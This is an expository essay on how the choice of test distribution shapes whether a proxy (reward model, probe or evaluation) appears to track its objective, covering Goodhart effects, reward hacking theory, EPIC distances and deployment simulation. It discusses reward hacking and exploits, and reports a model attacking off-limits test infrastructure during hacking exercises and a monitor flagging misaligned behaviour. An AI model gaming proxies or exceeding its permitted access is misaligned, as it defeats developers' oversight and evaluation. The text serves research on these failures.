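# Choosing the distribution on which to test whether a proxy tracks the intended objective

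## What it means for a proxy to agree with an objective

In machine learning, a proxy is a measurable score, label or classifier that developers use in place of their intended objective. That objective might be "answers that a well-informed user would be glad to have received", which developers can measure only by paying people to judge answers one at a time, and sometimes cannot measure at all. The proxy is cheaper but sometimes wrong, and how often it is wrong depends on which cases they check.

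Developers of language models rely on several proxies. A reward model scores how good a response is, and developers train a language model to produce responses that earn high scores. Reward models learn from preference data, which record which of two responses an annotator preferred. These records are also a proxy. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) note in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that annotators sometimes choose a response that only appears to match what they wanted. A behavioural evaluation is a set of prompts that developers run through a model to estimate how often it misbehaves. A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's internal activations (the numbers the network computes while it processes a prompt) and outputs a score for some property of that prompt.

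Probes show how strongly agreement can depend on the cases tested. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes at Google DeepMind to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, mostly without very long prompts in the training data. One of these probes missed 9.98% of the attacks in a test set of short prompts, but 87.88% in a test set where the same sort of request appeared among whole repositories of code. The probe and its threshold were the same in both tests, but the reference distribution, the distribution of inputs and outputs over which one measures agreement, was different.

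Any useful claim that an imperfect proxy agrees with an objective is a claim about some restricted or weighted set of cases. This follows from a result in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022), which calls a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected value of the true reward. A stochastic policy is a rule, such as a language model, that gives a probability to each action or response in each situation. Over the set of all stochastic policies, a proxy that ranks any policies differently from the true reward can be unhackable only if one of the two rewards is constant, and a constant reward is useless for training.

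### Four ways to choose the cases

A broad-coverage distribution gives weight to all plausible cases, however rare. The simplest example is the uniform distribution. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) use it in a theorem about reward models in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measuring accuracy over all pairs of possible outputs to a prompt and counting each pair equally. The possible outputs are all token sequences up to a maximum length, so most pairs consist of text that no language model would write.

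A deployment-weighted distribution weights each case by how often it occurs in real use. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a direct way to approximate this distribution for behavioural evaluations. The company takes recent conversations with an older model, removes that model's last reply, has the candidate model write a new one, and counts how often the new replies show some undesired behaviour.

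An adversarial distribution consists of cases selected or built because the proxy or the model is likely to fail on them. Kramár and colleagues built one for their probes by having a language model rewrite each known attack request as a narrative that contains the attack. They checked that the answer to each rewritten prompt was still harmful.

A post-optimization distribution is the distribution of outputs a policy produces after training or selection has raised its score on the proxy. Preference data comes from this distribution when annotators compare responses written by the updated policy rather than the starting policy. Gao and colleagues recommend collecting these fresh comparisons and periodically training a new reward model on them.

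### Measures of agreement

Most of the measures in this field are averages of one form. Let x stand for a case, which may be a prompt, a prompt with a response, or a prompt with two responses. Let p(x) be the weight of that case in the reference distribution, and let a(x) be 1 if the proxy and the objective agree on it and 0 if they do not. If x stands for a whole category of cases, a(x) is the share of the category on which they agree. Average agreement is then

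A(p) = Σ p(x) a(x).

The usual measure for reward models is pairwise accuracy, because developers train them on comparisons. Annotators find it easier to say which of two responses is better than to give one an absolute grade, so developers fit the scores to these choices, generally with the Bradley–Terry model. In this model, the probability that an annotator prefers response i to response j is 1/(1 + exp(−(r_i − r_j))), where r_i and r_j are the two scores. A response that scores one point higher has a 73% chance of being preferred, and one that scores two points higher has an 88% chance. Training adjusts the reward model to maximize the probability of the choices in the data. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so the comparisons do not fix a zero point.

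Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs that the reward model orders the same way as the objective. Random guessing gives 50%. Razin and colleagues include the distribution over pairs in the definition and ask which prompts and pairs should be used to measure accuracy. Benchmarks use varied prompts with responses from many sources, but during training the reward model scores only the current policy's responses to the training prompts. Accuracy also treats every wrong ordering as equally bad. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) argues that some wrong orderings do no harm when developers train a policy on the scores, and that a few even help. A full account of a proxy's value would need to include the effect of each error as well as its frequency.

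Measuring agreement for a classifier, such as a probe, takes two numbers, because a single accuracy figure would hide too much. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the classifier flags, and the false negative rate is the share of harmful cases that it misses. Each is one minus an average agreement, with p restricted to harmless cases for the false positive rate and to harmful cases for the false negative rate. Suppose one request in ten thousand is an attack. A probe that never flags anything then agrees with the correct label 99.99% of the time. A probe with a false positive rate of 0.3% and a false negative rate of 10% agrees less often, though it catches nine attacks in ten, and about 33 of its 34 alarms are false. To account for the rarity of attacks, Kramár and colleagues set their thresholds by minimizing an error in which the false positive rate on ordinary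 traffic counts ten times as much as the rate of missed attacks.

When the proxy and the objective are both numbers, researchers often use the Pearson correlation to measure their agreement. It is the covariance of the two divided by the product of their standard deviations, and it ranges from −1 to 1. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses it to define a proxy, which must correlate positively with the true reward over the situations and actions that arise under a base policy. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) writes out the formula, in which the means and variances also come from the base policy.

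Correlation is not a simple average like A(p), and it can fall without the proxy getting worse on any case. Suppose the proxy equals the objective plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. If the objective's standard deviation across cases is 2, the correlation is 0.89. On a narrower set of cases, where the objective's standard deviation is 0.5, the correlation is 0.45, although the typical error is the same. A low correlation among the outputs of a highly optimized policy may therefore partly reflect how similar in quality those outputs are.

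### One proxy, four verdicts

Suppose the cases a proxy might be used on fall into four groups. The proxy agrees with the objective on 98% of ordinary cases, 80% of unusual cases, 40% of tricky cases, and 5% of exploits, where a high score goes with a bad result. The table gives the average agreement under four ways of weighting the groups.

| Reference distribution | Ordinary (98%) | Unusual (80%) | Tricky (40%) | Exploits (5%) | Average agreement |
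|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 56% |
| Deployment | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.009 | 0.001 | 97% |
| Stress test | 0 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 45% |
| Optimized policy | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 25% |

For the optimized policy, the sum is 0.1 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.40 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.253. Although the proxy is the same in every row, a developer could truthfully report 97% agreement and a critic 25%.

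The weights also determine which repairs a team will prioritize if it ranks them by a single average. Raising agreement on exploits from 5% to 100% would increase the deployment average by less than a tenth of a percentage point, but the average under the optimized policy by 66.5 points. Raising agreement on ordinary cases to 100% would add 1.9 points to the deployment average and 0.2 points to the average under the optimized policy.

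### When the inputs change and when the answers change

Moving from one row of the table to another changes how often each kind of case occurs, but not the correct answer to any case. Statisticians call this covariate shift. A covariate is an input variable. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a classifier that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to classify cartoons. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) writes the shift as a change in the joint distribution from p(x)p(y|x) to q(x)p(y|x), where x is the input, y is the correct label, and p(y|x) is the unchanged rule that links them.

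There is a limit to how far average agreement can move under covariate shift. The total variation distance between two distributions, TV(p, q), is the largest difference between the probabilities they can assign to the same event, as *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) explains. The event with the largest difference is "the case is one to which p gives more weight than q", so TV(p, q) is the sum of p(x) − q(x) over exactly those cases. The difference between two averages is

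A(p) − A(q) = Σ [p(x) − q(x)] a(x).

Since a(x) lies between 0 and 1, the positive terms add up to at most TV(p, q), and the other terms can only lower the total. Swapping p and q gives the same bound in the other direction. The averages of a(x) under p and q therefore differ by at most the total variation distance between p and q.

In the example, the distance between the deployment weights and the optimized policy's weights is 0.85, and the two averages differ by 0.71. The stress test is even further from deployment, at 0.95, but the averages differ by only 0.52. Distance limits how much the averages can differ, but the actual difference also depends on whether the extra weight falls where the proxy is worst. A limit of 0.85 is also too loose to be much use in practice. The bound is informative when the two distributions overlap heavily, and optimization tends to destroy that overlap.

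None of this holds if the correct label changes, which researchers call concept shift. Suppose a company revises its rules so that a model should answer a class of medical questions it used to refuse. If users ask the same questions as before, p(x) does not change and the total variation distance is zero. But an evaluation that grades answers by the old rules now disagrees with the objective on all the medical questions in that class, because a(x) has changed. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* gives the extreme case, a yes-or-no task in which every label flips while the inputs stay the same.

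Learning theory treats changes in the inputs and changes in the labelling rule as separate sources of error. *Lecture 2* (Tian, 2024) presents a bound on the error of a classifier that is trained on one distribution and used on another. The bound adds the lowest error that any classifier of the chosen type could achieve on the new distribution, a term for learning from a finite sample, twice the total variation distance between the input distributions, and twice the average difference between the old and new labelling rules. The last two terms are doubled because the proof switches between distributions twice, once for the learned classifier and once for the best one. Importance weighting, which reweights a sample from one distribution to estimate averages under another, can address the change in inputs but not the change in labels.

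Whether a change counts as covariate shift or concept shift depends on how fully x describes a case. If x is the complete prompt and response, the same response gets the same grade under a fixed standard of quality, whoever wrote it. If x is only the length of the response, the relation between x and quality can change completely when a different model writes the response. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) allows for incomplete descriptions by letting the label vary at random for a given x, which covers noisy labels and hidden factors that affect both input and label. When the cases are described more fully, much of what looks like a broken relationship between a proxy and an objective turns out to be a shift to different cases.

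### Optimizing against a proxy

The simplest way to optimize against a reward model is best-of-n, which draws n responses from the starting policy and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. Suppose the deployment weights in the table describe the starting policy's responses, so that one in a thousand is an exploit, and the reward model scores every exploit above every other response. The kept response is then an exploit if at least one of the n draws is, which has probability 1 − 0.999ⁿ. This is about 1% at n = 10 and rises to about 70%, the share in the table's last row, at n = 1,200. Reinforcement learning instead changes the policy itself, step by step, to make high-scoring responses more probable.

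Researchers usually measure how far either method has moved the policy with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For an optimized policy π and a starting policy π₀, this is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over responses y drawn from π. It is zero if the policies are identical and infinite if π produces something that π₀ never would. The chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself instead of its logarithm, so it penalizes rare, heavily upweighted responses much more. For best-of-n, Gao and colleagues calculate the KL divergence as log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 6 nats (units of natural logarithm) at n = 1,000 and about 10 at n = 60,000, the largest n they tried.

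"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" warns against using KL divergence to compare different methods of optimization. Changes to a policy that are unrelated to the reward can increase the divergence without changing either score, while a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal. In the exploit example, best-of-1,200 sampling produces a policy about 6.1 nats from the original. A policy that moved 70% of its probability directly onto exploits, and left everything else in proportion, would have the same share of exploits at 4.2 nats.

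Checking whether optimization has helped requires measuring the intended objective, but collecting enough human judgements to do so is expensive. Gao and colleagues instead used a gold reward, a trusted score that stands in for the objective in an experiment. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to provide this score and to label 100,000 pairs of responses. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels and used them as proxies. This let them optimize a policy against a proxy and measure the gold reward at every step. The policy has entered overoptimization when further gains on the proxy come with losses on the gold reward.

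Researchers still use this design with newer models. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and generated up to 300,000 comparisons from a single fixed policy's responses. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on data with different shares of flipped labels and used each in turn as the gold reward for the other nine. However, a gold reward is itself a learned model, and Gao and colleagues concede that their set-up leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people really want. They also note that reward models may be similar to one another in ways that they are not similar to people.

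### Four Goodhart effects

Overoptimization is an instance of Goodhart's law, commonly quoted as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind it. In the paper's basic model, G(s) is the value of the goal in state s, M(s) is the value of the metric, and a regulator keeps only the states in which M(s) is at least some threshold c. This selection changes the distribution of states from p(s) to p(s | M(s) ≥ c).

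Regressional Goodhart occurs whenever one selects on a noisy metric. States with a high metric value M tend to have both a high goal value G and an error that inflates M. Selecting for high M favours both, so G turns out lower than M would indicate. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. The selected states are still of a familiar kind, and if the goal and noise are normally distributed, the size of the effect is predictable. Gao and colleagues show that the expected share of the metric's gain that is real equals Var(G)/(Var(G) + Var(noise)), or one half if the two variances are equal. Under those assumptions, more selection never hurts. With other noise distributions it can. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the tail of the discrepancy between metric and goal determines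 whether pushing the metric further becomes merely useless or harmful, with long tails making harm more likely.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection favours cases that were rare or absent in the data used to establish the relationship between the metric and the goal. The metric may be a simplification that worked well enough in the observed range, or the relationship itself may be different outside that range. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of wind gauges that read too low when the wind is stronger than they can withstand. Gao and colleagues suggest that a reward model may learn to favour length without limit if longer answers are always better in its training data. They attribute the eventual fall of the gold reward in their experiments mainly to extremal Goodhart. It is harder to foresee than the regressional effect because data from the original range may contain no sign of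 it.

Causal Goodhart occurs when someone intervenes on the system and so changes the joint distribution of metric and goal. Results on two school tests may correlate because both reflect knowledge of the subject. If a teacher then drills general test-taking skill, both scores can rise while the correlation between them weakens. Reweighting the earlier results would not reproduce the new ones. Informative answers from a language model tend to be long, so selecting answers that are already long yields informative ones, but padding an answer does not make it more informative. Gao and colleagues apply the term to selection as well as intervention, and expect the effect to look much like regressional Goodhart in their data.

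Adversarial Goodhart involves a second agent that has its own goals and acts on its knowledge of the metric. Manheim and Garrabrant recall the story of colonial officials in India who paid for dead cobras, which led people to breed them. Here the distribution of cases depends on the proxy, because the agent seeks out or creates cases where the proxy's failure benefits it. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a critique of Garrabrant's earlier version of the scheme, objects that this category is too broad and that it refers to agents, while the regressional and extremal categories refer to statistics. The objection is reasonable, since Manheim and Garrabrant say that an adversary can work through any of the other mechanisms. No particular change of distribution defines the adversarial effect, and a fixed set of past attacks can go out of date as soon as the developer repairs the proxy and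 the attackers respond.

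## The case for testing across the whole range of behaviour

Developers often use a proxy under different conditions from those in which they tested it. They may train a new policy against an old reward model, switch to a stronger optimization method, or move a robot's reward function from one building to another. Each change alters the cases on which the proxy has to be right, and nobody can list the new cases in advance. The argument for broad coverage is that a proxy should therefore agree with the objective on any behaviour that might occur, and a test should give some weight to all such behaviour.

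*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) makes this argument against the usual way of checking a learned reward function, which is to train a policy on it and look at what the policy does. Suppose an agent can reach three states, and its user prefers A to B and B to C, but the learned reward function ranks them A, C, B. The agent goes to A, as the user wanted, so the check reveals no error. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the worst of the three for the user. A test that also compared B with C would have revealed the error.

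Changing the policy can expose such an error even if the environment stays the same. Gleave and colleagues learned two reward functions by adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which infers a reward from expert demonstrations while training a policy, the generator, alongside it. The task was to steer a point mass around a wall to a goal. The two generators earned returns (total true reward) of −5.43 and −5.05, about the same as the −5.19 of policies trained on the true reward. But new policies trained from scratch on the learned rewards in the same maze earned only −27.3 and −30.7. The learned rewards were apparently reasonable on the generators' own behaviour but poor on the behaviour of a policy that was still learning, so testing them only on the generators' behaviour would have missed the error.

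Developers also may not be able to predict which behaviour an optimizer will find. Skalse and colleagues give the example of Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot. Other researchers found a cartwheeling gait for it that beat earlier results by so much that it broke the simulator.

### The EPIC distance

Gleave and colleagues propose the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC) distance, which compares two reward functions without training a policy. Here, a reward function R(s, a, s′) gives a number to each transition from a state s to the next state s′ by an action a. A policy's return is the sum of its rewards, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1.

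The first step removes differences that have no effect on the best policy. Designers often add hints to a reward function, for example a bonus for getting closer to the goal. If the hint has the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where the potential Φ is any function that gives each state a number, it is called potential shaping. The potential of each state is added on arrival and subtracted on departure, so over a long run only the potential of the initial state remains. No policy can affect that, so the ranking of policies stays the same. EPIC replaces each reward function with a canonical version:

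C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)].

The capital letters stand for random states and actions, drawn independently from distributions the evaluator chooses. If R contains potential shaping, the first term in the brackets contributes −γΦ(s′) and the second contributes Φ(s), which cancel the shaping on the transition itself. The third term cancels the remaining constants. Two reward functions that differ only by potential shaping therefore have the same canonical version.

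The second step computes the Pearson correlation ρ between the two canonical versions on transitions drawn from a coverage distribution, EPIC's reference distribution. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for a perfect positive correlation, about 0.71 for no correlation and 1 for a perfect negative correlation. Multiplying a reward function by a positive constant does not change the distance.

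Gleave and colleagues illustrate EPIC distance with two reward functions, Path and Cliff, on a grid of nine cells. If every move succeeds, the two have the same optimal policies, so they would seem equivalent if we trained a policy on each. But the EPIC distance between them is 0.27. The difference matters if the floor is slippery, because the best policy for Cliff takes a detour that lowers reward by 1 to avoid the risk of slipping into a cell that lowers it by 4.

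### The regret bound and the factor K

Suppose R_A is the true reward and R_B the proxy. The regret is the true return that a designer loses by using the policy that is optimal for R_B instead of the one that is optimal for R_A. Gleave and colleagues prove that

regret ≤ 16 K ‖R_A‖₂ D(R_A, R_B) / (1 − γ),

where D is the EPIC distance and ‖R_A‖₂ measures the overall size of the true rewards. The factor K links the test to the policies. It must be large enough that, for every transition, K times its probability under the coverage distribution is at least the probability that either optimal policy makes that transition at any given time step.

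If an optimal policy makes some transition with probability 0.2 at some step, and the coverage distribution gives that transition a probability of 0.001, K must be at least 200. If the coverage distribution leaves the transition out, no value of K is large enough, so there is no guarantee. K is smallest when the coverage distribution resembles the behaviour of the two optimal policies. But finding those policies is the computationally intensive step that EPIC is meant to avoid, and the policies change with the environment.

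A uniform distribution over transitions avoids this problem because it covers whatever the optimal policies do. K is then at most |S|²|A|, the number of states squared times the number of actions, but the resulting bound is weak. With ten states, four actions and a discount factor of 0.99, K can be as high as 400. The bound then multiplies the distance by 16 × 400 × 100 = 640,000, before accounting for the size of the rewards, so only a tiny distance would guarantee anything useful. Gleave and colleagues therefore recommend broad coverage of plausible transitions, since leaving out impossible ones reduces K.

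In *STARC*, Skalse, Farnik and colleagues (2023), including Gleave, object that the bound limits regret in proportion to the size of the rewards, which can be large even when the best and worst policies earn almost the same return. A policy could then stay within the bound and still earn the worst possible return. STARC distances take the environment's dynamics into account and bound regret as a share of the gap between the best and worst returns. In tests on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments, the correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC with uniform coverage and 0.856 for the comparable STARC distance. EPIC was therefore still informative in these tests, although its formal guarantee is weaker than it first appears.

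### The Mirage experiment

Gleave and colleagues also designed a reward function, Mirage, to make their own measure fail. It is identical to the true reward in the point-mass maze except near one spot, where the reward is higher than at the goal. The spot is far from the agent's starting point, on the other side of the wall.

The researchers measured Mirage's distance from the true reward under three coverage distributions, which came from a random policy, an expert policy trained on the true reward, and a mixture of the two with a 5% chance of switching policies at each step. They did the same for four learned rewards: one fitted directly to true reward values, one learned from preference comparisons, and the two AIRL rewards. They also trained policies on each reward function with nine random seeds and recorded the average true return. The table gives the distances multiplied by 1,000.

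| Reward function | Random | Expert | Mixture | Return after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.04 | −5.19 |
| Regression | 35.8 | 33.7 | 26.1 | −5.47 |
| Preferences | 68.7 | 100 | 56.8 | −5.57 |
| AIRL (states only) | 572 | 520 | 404 | −27.3 |
| AIRL (states and actions) | 776 | 930 | 894 | −30.7 |
| Mirage | 17.0 | 0.05 | 397 | −30.4 |

On the expert's transitions, Mirage's measured distance from the true reward was the same as the true reward's distance from itself, which is the 0.05 of approximation error in the first row. On random transitions, Mirage's distance was about half the regression reward's and a quarter of the preference reward's. An evaluator who relied on either distribution would have chosen Mirage over two rewards that produce near-expert policies. Only the mixture led to the right choice, because the expert's actions often take the agent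 around the wall and the random actions then take it off the direct route to the goal, so some of the transitions pass near the mirage.

The 17.0 figure is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 3.49 to 35.2, probably because random behaviour reaches the mirage so rarely that a few visits change the result a lot. Even so, the whole interval is below the one for the regression reward, though only just, since that one starts at 35.5.

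Breadth alone was not enough to expose Mirage. In another test, Gleave and colleagues drew the components of each state and next state independently from a normal distribution, so most of the transitions were physically impossible. Mirage's distance was 0.06, while those of the regression and preference rewards rose to 398 and 433. The experiment therefore supports covering what agents might plausibly do rather than everything conceivable. The successful mixture also depended on an expert trained on the true reward. Designers who have only a proxy would have to build their mixture from other policies, with no assurance that any of them would get around the wall.

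The results support the argument about reuse. Gleave and colleagues moved the wall and trained new policies on the same reward functions. Policies trained on the regression and preference rewards had returns of −6.30 and −5.04, compared with −6.59 for the true reward and −29.1 for Mirage. Distances measured with the mixture in the first maze had correctly separated good rewards from bad ones in the second maze.

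More recent evidence is less favourable. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) studies systems in which a language model writes reward code for a simulated robot, trains policies on it and revises the code. The researchers measured the EPIC distance between the resulting rewards and each benchmark's own reward. The rank correlation between this distance and the benchmark score was −0.08 on one set of tasks and +0.08 on another, so closeness to the benchmark's reward did not predict success. The coverage distribution may partly explain this, because it consisted of transitions from a competent policy, the kind of coverage that failed to detect Mirage. The regret bound also applies only to optimal policies, and the results of a limited training run may depend more on how easy a reward is to learn from.

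### Impossible transitions and meaningless text

EPIC's canonical version samples the next state S′ independently of the state before it, so the formula includes rewards for jumps that could never happen. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a home robot that teleports across a room. A learned reward function was not trained on such jumps, so its outputs for them are likely to be arbitrary, and EPIC averages these outputs into the result.

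Wulfe and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a reward function that equals a shaped version of the true reward on possible transitions and returns random noise on impossible ones. In a simulated task of avoiding bouncing balls, policies trained on it did as well as policies trained on the shaped reward without the noise. Yet its EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.642 on random behaviour, close to the 0.71 of unrelated functions. EPIC also misranked learned rewards in a robot-arm task. It put a preference-based reward closer to the true reward (0.165) than a regression reward (0.182), although policies trained on the preference-based reward earned 32.8 and those trained on the regression reward earned 82.3. When the researchers trained the regression reward on impossible transitions as well, its EPIC distance fell to 0.027, which supports their view that those transitions had distorted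 the comparison.

Their remedy, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), uses a model of the environment to predict which states can follow each action. It replaces the independent draws in the canonical formula with

C_T(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)],

where S′ is now a state that could follow s, and S″ is one that could follow s′. The shaping still cancels. DARD gave the reward with added noise a distance of zero, and on random behaviour in the robot-arm task it put the regression reward (0.050) closer than the preference reward (0.064).

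However, DARD assumes that the environment's dynamics will stay much the same, so it loses some of the benefit of broad coverage. Gleave and colleagues deliberately included transitions that cannot happen in training, since they may be possible in deployment. The disagreement is about which changes to expect. Some transitions, such as a household robot teleporting, will stay impossible, but a robot trained on carpet may have to work on a wet floor.

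DARD has other limits. Wulfe and colleagues found it unsuitable where neighbouring transitions have nearly equal rewards, as in the point-mass maze. Skalse, Farnik and colleagues note that it has no regret bound, and that the last term of its formula can still include impossible transitions, because S″ follows s′ rather than the random state S′. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) adds that both EPIC and DARD are designed for samples that include nearly all the relevant transitions, which few real datasets do.

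A uniform distribution over token sequences consists mostly of gibberish, which is the language model counterpart of teleportation. People have no preference between two meaningless strings, and nobody has trained the reward model on them. A reward model could get every pair of readable answers wrong with no visible effect on its accuracy on the uniform distribution. In practice, broad coverage has to mean a varied collection of responses that some model might write, which is what the builders of reward model test sets try to gather.

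### How grouping changes a uniform average

Leaving out impossible cases does not settle what "uniform" means, because the result depends on how the evaluator divides up the cases that remain. In the earlier example, the uniform average over four groups was 56%. Suppose the evaluator now splits the ordinary cases into two kinds, such as questions about cooking and questions about travel, with 98% agreement on each. The average over five groups is

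(98 + 98 + 80 + 40 + 5) / 5 = 64%.

Splitting the exploits into two kinds instead gives 46%. Neither the proxy nor the objective has changed, and both groupings are reasonable.

Continuous quantities raise the same difficulty. A uniform distribution over the joint angles of a robot arm is not uniform over the positions of its hand. An evaluator who weights all cases equally has already decided which differences make cases distinct, so a uniform distribution is no more neutral than one with explicit weights.

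Reporting agreement for each group, or the lowest agreement in any group, partly solves the problem. In the example, the lowest figure is 5% under all three groupings. It can still change if a group is split in a way that separates better cases from worse ones, but adding more kinds of easy question cannot raise it. However, a rare and harmless category can then determine how the whole proxy is judged.

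### Proxies that are right about every policy

The strictest form of broad coverage, Skalse and colleagues' condition for an unhackable proxy, uses no weights. The condition fails if the proxy and the true reward rank even one pair of policies in a given set in opposite ways.

They illustrate this with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth more to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable as long as the robot either cleans a room or does not, because switching from one set of rooms to another then never raises the proxy reward while lowering the true reward.

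That changes if the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy always cleans only the attic, which earns 1 on both the proxy and the true reward. Another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time, which earns 0.5 on the proxy and 1.5 on the true reward. The proxy then ranks the two policies in the wrong order.

The general result, that only an equivalent proxy or a constant reward avoids such reversals over all stochastic policies, has a geometric explanation. A policy's return is the sum, over all states and actions, of the reward multiplied by the discounted number of times the policy takes that action in that state. Each policy is thus a point in a space of visit counts, and each reward function has a direction in which returns rise fastest. Let r be this direction for the true reward and q the direction for the proxy, both scaled to length 1. If q and r differ, a small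 move in the direction q − r raises the proxy return and lowers the true return, each in proportion to 1 − q·r. Such a move is always possible from any policy that gives every action nonzero probability.

Considering only good policies does not avoid the result. Skalse and colleagues prove that it also holds for the set of all policies within some margin of the best return, and for the set of nearly deterministic policies. More generally, it holds for any set that contains some policy and all sufficiently small variations on that policy.

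For finite sets of policies, however, Skalse and colleagues show that every true reward has some unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a missing condition, that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on a single line. The proof changes the true reward gradually towards one that reverses some ranking, and stops when two policies first become tied. This shows that a suitable proxy exists, but it offers little practical help because a reward model learned from data may not be one. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also extends the analysis to world models, the learned simulators that some agents use for planning. Ranking errors are again essentially unavoidable over large sets of policies, and for world models there is no general guarantee even for a finite set.

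Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is "arguably too strict". It counts any loss, however small. It also treats both kinds of reversal alike, although a policy with a low proxy return and a high true return is usually harmless because training is unlikely to find it. In their example, an agent learning to wash dishes will not happen to solve climate change. A hackable proxy also need not lead to hacking in practice.

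Researchers can weaken the definition by shrinking the set of policies. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that its repaired proxy is unhackable over two policies, the proxy's optimal policy and a reference policy. Other work defines hacking as a loss relative to the starting policy. Skalse and colleagues suggest ignoring reversals in which the true returns differ by less than some tolerance, or counting how many policies the proxy misorders. They note that the count would seem to require assumptions about how likely optimization is to encounter each policy, so an evaluator who uses it still has to choose a distribution.

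## The case for testing on the traffic a model will meet

A developer about to release a language model wants to know how much harm it will do. Over N conversations, the expected harm is

N Σ p(x) f(x) h(x),

where p(x) is the share of conversations of kind x, f(x) is the probability that the model fails in such a conversation, and h(x) is the harm that a failure does. Hard test prompts can help to estimate f(x) for the kinds of conversation they cover. They contain no information about p(x), because whoever compiled the test decided how many prompts of each kind to include. In a random sample of real conversations, each kind turns up about as often as it does in use. The share of failures in the sample therefore estimates the overall failure rate, Σ p(x) f(x), and nobody has to list the kinds of conversation or guess how common they are. This is the main argument for a deployment-weighted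 distribution.

A model's failure rate on hard tasks can be very different from its rate in ordinary work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report that accompanied a new model, reports both rates for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. On hacking exercises that OpenAI chose for their difficulty, Sol mounted a substantial attack on an off-limits part of the test system 55.4% of the time. On 54,218 coding tasks from OpenAI's own staff, a monitor flagged seriously misaligned behaviour in 0.135% of Sol's attempts. The two tests measured different behaviour, so the choice of tasks does not explain the whole gap, but the higher figure would still be a very poor forecast for ordinary coding.

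The precision of an estimate from real traffic depends on how many failures the sample contains. If a failure occurs at rate r and the sample has n conversations, the expected count is nr and the relative standard error is about 1/√(nr). For a failure that occurs 10 times in 100,000 conversations, a sample of 200,000 should contain about 20 cases, so the standard error is about 22% of the rate. OpenAI gives 1 in 200,000 as roughly the lowest rate its own method can measure. At that rate, the same sample would contain one case on average.

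### How deployment simulation works

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) tests how well OpenAI's method predicts a candidate model X's behaviour after release. The researchers draw user messages uniformly at random from recent conversations with an earlier model Y, give X each conversation up to and including the chosen message (the prefix), and have X write a new reply. An automated auditor searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour not yet on the researchers' list. For each kind on the list, the researchers write a grading prompt, which a language model uses to label every reply. The share of replies it flags is the forecast, r(X→Y). After X is released, the researchers apply the same grading prompts to its real conversations and compare the realized rate, r(X), with the forecast.

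The simulation stops after one reply because the user's later messages in the old conversation respond to what Y wrote. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve the estimates.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each were with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. It tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concerned disallowed or harmful content, such as hate or encouragement of self-harm, and nine concerned conduct such as inventing facts or lying about a tool's results. The sample covered a large part of ChatGPT's use, but it left out temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files, traffic from other companies' software, and users who had not agreed to let OpenAI use their data to improve its models.

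Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with two simpler forecasts. One used the previous model's rates unchanged. The other used OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a set of real conversations in which earlier models had given bad replies. To forecast failure rates in real use from those on these prompts, they fitted a line for each category to the logarithms of the two rates for three earlier models. The set was not built for this purpose, since OpenAI warns in its GPT-5.4 system card that error rates on these prompts do not represent average traffic.

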